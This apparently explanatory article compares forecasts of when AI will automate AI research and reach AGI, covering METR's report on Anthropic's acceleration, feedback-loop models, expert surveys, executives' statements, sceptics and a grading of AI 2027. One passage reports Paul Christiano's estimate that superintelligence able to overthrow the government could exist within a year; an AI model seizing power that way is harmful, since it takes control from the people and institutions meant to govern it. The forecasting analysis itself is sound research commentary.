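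This result is less secure than it sounds because it depends on how fast software efficiency grows, and the paper lists several estimates that lead to different answers.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the authors' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, 9% is already enough. But the requirement could also be higher, because the return to research is lower if research input is growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

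The 9% is also an average over a period in which the gain from each point probably rose. At 15% per point, Anthropic's staff would have had to be about 12 times as productive with Opus 4.8. They reported a factor of 12 this autumn, but with a newer internal model that presumably scores higher. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this doubling implies a gain of more than 15% per point if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart.

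Naam is much more sceptical and thinks the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. On Cunningham's scale, that would be 1.5 to 3% per point, or a gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. His estimate has some support from a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would leave the loop 3.5 to seven times too weak. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether Anthropic's staff are right about how much AI helps them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam explains that he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

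Tom Davidson, who in 2023 published an early formal model of AI speeding up its own development, also has a toy model of a "software-only singularity", in which software improves itself faster and faster without more chips. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model gives superintelligence in about a year if such a singularity happens. Because the model assumes the singularity, it is no evidence that the feedback from AI doing AI research is already strong enough to cause one.

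### A weak loop can still double the pace

METR's finding that progress has doubled may seem to refute the economists' estimate, but the two are compatible. Let G be the product of the three quantities above. If G is below 1 and other research inputs keep growing at their old rate, software progress eventually settles at

1 / (1 − G)

times the rate it would have without the loop. An average gain of 9% per point makes G about 0.56, so software progress would end up about 2.3 times as fast. That is close to the factor of 2.1 that METR's figures imply under the previous section's assumptions, although both calculations are too rough for the match to mean much.

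So Anthropic could be moving twice as fast as before without an intelligence explosion on the way. A weak feedback loop raises the pace at first, just as a strong one does, but then the pace levels off instead of continuing to climb. METR saw neither significant bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns, and thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But ordinary diminishing returns can also make the pace level off, and one year of data is not enough to rule that out.

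Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost one unit each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it free gives only a twofold gain. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Progress could also stall if a better algorithm helps only in very large training runs, because automated researchers may discover it long before the company has the chips to benefit.

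Revenue from more capable AI could have the opposite effect, because it pays for chips and data that make AI more capable still. These feedback loops add to G, and with the software loop at 0.56, they would need to contribute 0.44 for G to reach 1. The authors haven't yet estimated how strong these loops are, and they expect the larger economic ones to be slower.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and three colleagues published their update on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They wrote that they had hurried it because of the urgency, and that it might contain modelling errors, though very probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

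They start from the claim that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's two main figures lead there directly. Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, so the extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the extra:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

All of METR's uncertainty carries over to the result. METR's low and high values for the overall acceleration, 1.3 and 3, would give 1.24 and 2.6. Its estimate for all developers' models, 1.4, would give 1.32. If AI caused only half of the extra speed at Anthropic, the result would be 1.45.

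Lifland and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They must have converted the scenario's multipliers differently from the conversion in the previous section, which put Anthropic about on schedule.

### Seven dates for one milestone

The post mainly forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, and it uses several methods to do so.

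| Method | SAR arrives | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | METR's report |
| Staff's reported uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 | Anthropic staff's estimates |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings by its own models |
| Uplift per index point, using staff's reports | December 2027 | Anthropic staff's estimates and benchmark scores |
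| Uplift per index point, assuming no real automation a year ago | July 2027 | METR's report and benchmark scores |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | assumes a software-only singularity |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 (median) | METR's report |

The research taste method is based on the assumption that AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments will keep improving at its recent fast rate, without accelerating further, until it matches that of the best human researchers. The estimated date is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty in the inputs. On these numbers, an SAR would arrive in 2027 even if the feedback loop from AI research had stopped strengthening.

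The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But when METR ran its own test of AI-designed evaluations, its researchers found none of them useful. Choosing between possible next steps may be easier than thinking of a project worth doing.

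Extending the uplift that staff reported gives the latest date, even though it uses the most favorable data. Lifland and colleagues think that an exponential curve may be too cautious, which would make the date too late, and that the staff's estimates may be too high, which would make it too early.

The automation method extrapolates the graph behind Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research. A straight line from almost zero in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% early in 2028. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest, and people still supervise the tasks Claude leads, so leading every task in this sense would fall short of an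 SAR.

The uplift-per-point method concerns the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues needed. They averaged it over 16 points and found it too low. Lifland and colleagues argue that it must have risen recently, and project the rise forward. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole rise happened in the twelve months since, which makes the line steeper and moves the date from December to July.

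### What filtering the model does

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model. The forecast leaves the model's settings unchanged and uses only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those simulations reach an SAR by February 2027, three months after the post came out.

Most of these runs match METR's figure only if AI has good research taste. In the median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But METR described a speed-up inside Anthropic that came mainly from AI assisting people, with AI not yet able to make the most important contributions on its own. The runs may therefore match the speed-up while being wrong about its cause. If coding and other help doubled the pace, the harder part of reaching an SAR is still ahead.

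The authors also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. This made the forecast later, because runs that reach 1.7 in November typically climb faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, and the extra condition removes the steepest ones. Since adding one data point changes the forecast, the February date deserves little weight.

Few runs pass the filter. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues had published that forecast less than three months earlier, in August, and had written that better modelling and evidence made them "somewhat more confident".

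A result with a 4% chance under the model can be bad luck, but it should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was basically sound, and thought such a speed-up had a 30% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, the chance that the model is sound drops to 0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 35%. They would also have good reason to doubt the dates from the filtered runs, which come from the same model.

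Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong. They looked at changing its inputs and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. When the group replaced its 2025 model, it moved its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years, mostly because it had modelled more carefully how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. If the new model underestimates that help, some of that shift was a mistake.

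METR's estimate could be wrong instead. A true AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 would have been much less unlikely under the model, and METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. Filtering on exactly 1.7 excludes this possibility.

### What the authors conclude, and how far the methods agree

Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the authors now think an SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, at 35 to 65% before 2028. Previously, Lifland's median for the SAR was about 2030, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of one before 2029.

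The seven dates fall between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, but their agreement is weak evidence because most of them are not independent. Three of the methods depend directly on METR's report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Three others use figures that Anthropic's staff or models produced about Anthropic. Davidson's model assumes that the explosion happens. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if its benchmarks exaggerate its progress, most of the dates in the table would be too early for the same reason.

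Using several methods protects against some mistakes. An error in the AI Futures Model's equations wouldn't affect the automation graph, and inflated answers from staff wouldn't affect METR's benchmark result. But the seven dates amount to perhaps two or three separate pieces of evidence, all from one company, and they provide little information about whether OpenAI or Google has sped up.

The TED-AI forecast also requires rapid progress in the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these from the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which are all the loop needs. Progress could therefore keep accelerating in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check while AI improved slowly at everything else. An automated researcher might overcome this limit, perhaps by finding a method of learning from far fewer examples, but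 it would have to do so within months for TED-AI to arrive before 2028.

### How others reacted

*Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the update but warns that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Mowshowitz puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

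He also thinks that METR's report shouldn't have surprised people as much as it did. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If forecasters had believed the company's documents, they would have moved their dates in smaller steps over several months. Some of November's shift therefore came from forecasters starting to believe claims that Anthropic had already published.

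Paul Christiano reached a similar view partly by another route. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of three lectures, Christiano (2026) argues that AI capabilities will probably grow much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has automated mathematics. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he estimates a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His estimate is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI, although his milestone is more demanding.

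His argument from mathematics doesn't depend on METR. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than there had been in the whole previous decade, and that machine learning is similar enough for the same thing to happen there. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and has more computing bottlenecks. These differences are serious, because a program can check a formal proof quickly, while testing an idea for training a model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Mathematics is therefore close to the formula's case with no shortage of experiments, but machine learning may not be.

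Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her alongside Christiano and Kokotajlo, and notes that these circles are small and that Cotra and Christiano are married, so agreement among the three counts for less than it would among strangers. The article also quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra said the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. The article adds that even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

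Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, expects superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), from 24 November, is his reply to readers of his essay on the subject, including one who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work.

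Patel also asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Mowshowitz takes up the same question in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If the acceleration were mostly in narrow abilities, one would expect slower revenue growth. In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed extrapolating revenue as one way to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, and by that method slower growth means a later date. Revenue is also one of the few inputs that outsiders can check without Anthropic's permission.

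## What surveys, forecasting platforms and company leaders say

Christiano, Cotra and Kokotajlo belong to the same small community. Surveys reach far more people, many of whom give later dates, sometimes by decades. The wording of the questions explains only part of that gap.

### What the surveys asked

The most carefully worded question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and also questions superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year respondents would expect this if it happens.

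To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits this assumption. Without it, their chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

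AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Researchers answered its fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers.

In its main question, AI Impacts asks some participants when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

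Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, predict when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and succeed at an Atari game. To count as general, it must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to identify it as an AI, and assemble a complicated model car. Both dates depend partly on when someone runs the tests, so they may come later than the abilities themselves.

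The loosest definition of AGI comes from a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In the poll, AGI means a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside its original training.

| Who answered | When | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
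| FRI's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | AI can do every task | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | 26 July 2026 | weakly general AI | median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | 26 July 2026 | first general AI system | median October 2032 |
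| Cybernews' researchers | 1–9 October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | 22% say it exists; 66% say it exists or will within five years |

All these answers date from before METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic's acceleration.

### Why the dates lie decades apart

A stricter definition can add many years to a forecast even if the forecaster's view of AI stays the same. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to manage half the tasks in a typical desk job at the start of 2027, and expects the share it can't manage to halve every two years. In the slowest occupation, she also expects AI to manage half the tasks at the start of 2027, but expects the share it can't manage to halve only every four years.

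| Definition of AGI | Date on the same view of progress |
|---|---|
| 90% of tasks in a typical desk job | August 2031 |
| 90% of tasks in every desk job, including the slowest | April 2036 |
| 99% of tasks in a typical desk job | April 2038 |
| 99.9% of tasks in a typical desk job | December 2044 |

A forecaster could consistently answer 2031 in one survey and 2044 in another because the surveys use different criteria. FRI's criterion covers every occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one. AI Impacts' "every task" criterion is even stricter about the last few tasks, although it doesn't require a product to be on sale.

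A definition can also require people to use the AI. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known 2027 scenario, forecasts capability and use separately in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2034, that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge jobs. He then expects a gap before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it lasts under three years and a 50% chance that it lasts under ten. Adding the two medians gives 2044 for AI doing half of all knowledge work, though the true median is probably later because both distributions have long tails.

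Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) use a more lenient standard in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had experienced workers evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and project that if recent trends continue, AI will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient" quality 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. AGI as FRI defines it could still arrive much later, since doing adequate work on a written task is much easier than outperforming nine in ten professionals across a whole occupation.

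Strictness can't explain the 56-year gap between AI Impacts' two dates, though. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also take over every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why it is so much later. Different participants answered the two questions, but the gap is probably not due to chance, because AI Impacts also found "very different answers" in the 2023 round and added that this always happens. Perhaps people think of tests when asked about "tasks", but of surgeons and teachers when asked about "occupations".

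Newspapers usually quote the date for tasks rather than the one for occupations. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that averaging the two kinds of answer requires fitting a curve to each person's few answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps take judgement. With tasks and occupations weighted equally, the median expert in the 2023 data gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The median alone is a poor summary because experts disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

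Forecasts also depend on the conditions set in the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a forecast from the 2023 survey round that, "if science continues undisrupted", there is a 10% chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. FRI sets no such condition, so its panellists have to allow for wars, bans and slowdowns.

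The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asks about agreement among panellists, which may come years after the technology. In October, 22% of Cybernews' researchers thought AGI already existed, while most of their colleagues didn't. The panel format has caused confusion before. FRI revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that, on one question, the paper had presented forecasts of what other panellists would say as plain probabilities.

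Survey results also depend on when the fieldwork was done. AI Impacts' median for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The last five-year drop took fourteen months. At that rate, a survey in November 2026 would give about 2034. This is only an illustration, because the median barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but it shows how out of date a survey can be when it takes 21 months to appear. All three revisions were towards earlier dates, which also suggests that researchers have been slow to adjust. If their forecasts had already reflected everything they knew, the revisions should have gone both ways.

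### The disagreement that remains

The forecasts of the FRI panel and the AI Futures Project differ by more than their definitions can explain. TED-AI would meet most of FRI's standard, because it has to beat top experts and FRI requires only the 90th percentile. Even with several years added for a commercial release, lower costs and agreement among the panel, the project's 35 to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 is far from the panel's 20% by 2039. The project also assumes no deliberate slowdown, and it had METR's November report. Those differences matter, but much of the gap must come from a different view of how AI will progress.

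One of FRI's other questions supports this. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. When the survey opened, the best model could do tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. Even on METR's slowest trend, AI would reach eight hours by about August 2027. The experts were therefore expecting a well-measured trend to slow down soon, apart from any question about the wider economy.

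The panel is less conservative about AI's effects. On a ten-level scale of technologies, experts gave on average a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, the top level. The combined 35% is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their forecasts implied. The first figure is based on averages and the second on medians, so they aren't strictly comparable, but some panellists seem to think AI could transform the world without meeting FRI's definition of AGI.

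Medians also don't show how much the panellists disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, they asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

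The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes forecasts from a small pilot that METR ran with FRI (METR, 2025). Participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. Only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part, so a few individuals could account for much of the gap between the groups.

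### What company leaders expect

Murphy and colleagues note that nearly all their panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies warn about. But the companies make several kinds of statements.

| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but could take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the US government | powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 |
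| October 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | goals of an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | about 30% by 2027, and 60% by the end of 2028, for AI that could build its own successor |
| September 2026 | Amodei | AI improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry" |

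Amodei mostly describes what could happen, so almost no outcome would prove him wrong. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, and when Altman set it, he said the company might fail completely. Only Clark attached a probability to a deadline. Cunningham and colleagues compare his 60% with the pilot's 8 to 20%, which they describe as the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Clark's milestone is different, but an AI that could build its own successor would surely speed up progress a great deal, so he was far more confident than the forecasters.

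He may know something they don't, because company leaders see models months before anyone else. Anthropic had reported a speed-up before most forecasters believed it. Executives are also not the only people who talk this way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from those companies, because they publish less than they used to. If company researchers do know more, the 2042 median leaves out much of what they know.

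Anthropic's own research found that its staff expect more from AI than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff also report bigger gains today. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults say that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. Staff could have better models and more suitable work, or they could have overestimated their gains, as METR found programmers did when it timed their work.

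The commercial explanation is that AI companies need huge sums for chips, and investors will pay more for a company they believe is two years from automating research than for one they believe is twenty years away. Employees who own shares also benefit from that belief. Company leaders' forecasts have been too optimistic before. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks predictions for 2025 by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as missed.

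Self-interest alone doesn't explain why everyone who shares the concern does so. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark as authors, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who work at universities. Some company statements could also cost the companies money. Amodei has called for a slower pace at the frontier, and declaring that its research threshold has been reached commits Anthropic to expensive security.

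Staff at AI companies can be sincere and still be wrong in the same direction, because people who expect transformative AI within a few years are more likely to join those companies. Staff would therefore have shorter timelines than outsiders even if they learned nothing at work. This selection effect explains the survey of Anthropic's staff about as well as inside knowledge does, but it doesn't explain why METR's people concluded that progress had doubled after seeing the company's records. Inside knowledge is therefore a fairly convincing explanation for views about the present pace of research, but a much weaker one for predictions of a date years away, which nobody at the companies can check.

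### The case for a later date

Ege Erdil is one of the few sceptics who give a date. He worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. In April 2025 he expected remote work, meaning any job someone could do from a computer at home, to be fully automated around 2045. He argued that AI had gained each of its major abilities with a very large increase in computing power, and that the world can afford only a limited number of further increases. He thought the abilities still missing, such as staying on course through long projects and using common sense, might be the hardest because evolution spent so long refining them in people. He also doubted that AI researchers could speed up progress much without more chips for experiments.

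The economists' feedback formula also depends mainly on that last point. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic for the next year, but this is only weak evidence against Erdil, because a forecast for 2045 allows for several fast years before chips run short.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system that learns mainly from text lacks a working model of the physical world and can't plan by predicting what its actions will do. He has founded a company to build an alternative, so he has a commercial interest too. His own timeline is still fairly short. In 2024 he said that getting his approach to work would take years, "if not a decade", which could mean the early 2030s.

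Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He said that agents couldn't learn continuously from their work as an employee does, and that each further step in reliability took as much effort as the last. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. This change doesn't amount to a new AGI forecast, since coding agents could be good while everything else still takes ten years, but it is relevant to forecasts for 2027, which start with coding.

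Marcus has argued for years that such models are unreliable because they imitate patterns without understanding what they describe. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by the end of 2029, with tests that included working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Even if he is right about that, AI could still automate research, because a Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't need to pass tests such as the cooking one.

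LeCun, Karpathy and Marcus all think something important is missing from today's systems. Many researchers agree, and 52% in the Cybernews poll said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% hold both views. They may expect people or AI to make the breakthrough soon. The need for a new idea delays AGI by decades only if new ideas keep arriving at their old rate, which forecasters of an intelligence explosion dispute.

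### How far to defer to experts

Governments have tended to treat "AI experts" as if they all agreed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of a May 2023 statement in which Hinton and many others warned that AI could cause human extinction. Within two weeks, the UN Secretary-General cited scientists and experts who had declared AI an existential threat, without mentioning the deep divisions among experts.

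Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle whether AI will transform society, because the answer depends on whether machines can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether new ideas will overcome obstacles faster than new ones appear. Even a perfect understanding of today's models gives an engineer no special authority on these questions. Surveys don't solve this problem, because people who think AGI is a serious subject are more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports, for example, that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading it because he thought many questions took the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

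They are equally critical of sceptics who assume that growth must level off. A forecast that progress will stall also needs evidence. One of these sceptics, Theodore Modis, fitted an S-shaped curve to American internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72%, but it is now around 92%.

Their case has weakened in one respect since January 2025, because METR and Cunningham and colleagues have begun to measure whether ideas outpace obstacles in AI research. The measurements are poor, but more data would improve them, whereas it wouldn't resolve a difference in outlook. The views of people with access to unreleased models deserve considerable weight on how fast research is moving now, but less on when AI will do most desk work. That also depends on costs, regulation and employers, which economists and historians of technology have studied for longer.

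Fisher and Severini therefore want governments to consult a wider range of people, including philosophers, historians and political theorists. They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and states that expect AGI race to build it first. A government that defers to experts still has to choose between forecasters who disagree as much as Clark and FRI's panel do.

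## How earlier forecasts turned out

When forecasters disagree, their records can help us choose between them. Nobody can score the most important forecasts yet, because their dates haven't arrived. But *AI 2027* also made smaller predictions about 2025 and 2026, and its authors have begun to grade them.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February 2026, gave the scenario's numerical predictions an overall score of about 65%. The score measures how fast events moved relative to the scenario, so 100% means they kept pace with it and 50% means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months to get there, which is about a third of the predicted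 pace.

Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

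The overall figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Averaging all 15, seven of which were about computing power, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which lowered their own score to 58 to 66%. They reasonably preferred this method because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

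The scores also depend on choices the forecasters made when grading themselves. The time horizon scored 104% against a typical run of the 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but 66% against the faulty graph that the authors had actually shared as their prediction. AI's uplift to software research scored lowest, at 17%. One of the authors said in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, so the low score is weak evidence of how fast uplift was growing.

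Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that coding agents would take on more work but remain unreliable. Some of these predictions were easy, and they admitted that the passage on training a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade that prediction without naming the leading company.

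In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the pace to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's August update gave a range of 70 to 90%, but for a different set of predictions. The group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one with the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so some of the improvement may come from this change. The group also conceded that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, looked like a miss.

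The February post listed several figures to watch for the end of 2026. One was an AI uplift to software research of 1.9. METR's November report implies about 2.1 at Anthropic, on the assumptions explained earlier, so the prediction with the worst score in February may already have come true. Another was an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours in March. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it will be only about 23 hours at the end of December, a fifth of the target.

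### What a slower pace does to the dates

Dividing the time the scenario allowed for a milestone by the pace gives the time it would take at that pace. The superhuman coder was due about 23 months after publication, so at 75% of the scenario's pace it would take about 31 months. The table gives the resulting dates for the various scores, assuming that the pace stays constant.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
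|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | the scenario itself | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | top of the August range | June 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of all 15 predictions | August 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 75% | the July note | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 58% | February, lowest average of categories | August 2028 | end of 2029 |

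The February 2026 data can therefore support a forecast of the superhuman coder in either summer 2027 or summer 2028. For the Automated Coder, a weaker test, the group calculated an arrival date of mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and early 2028 at 60%.

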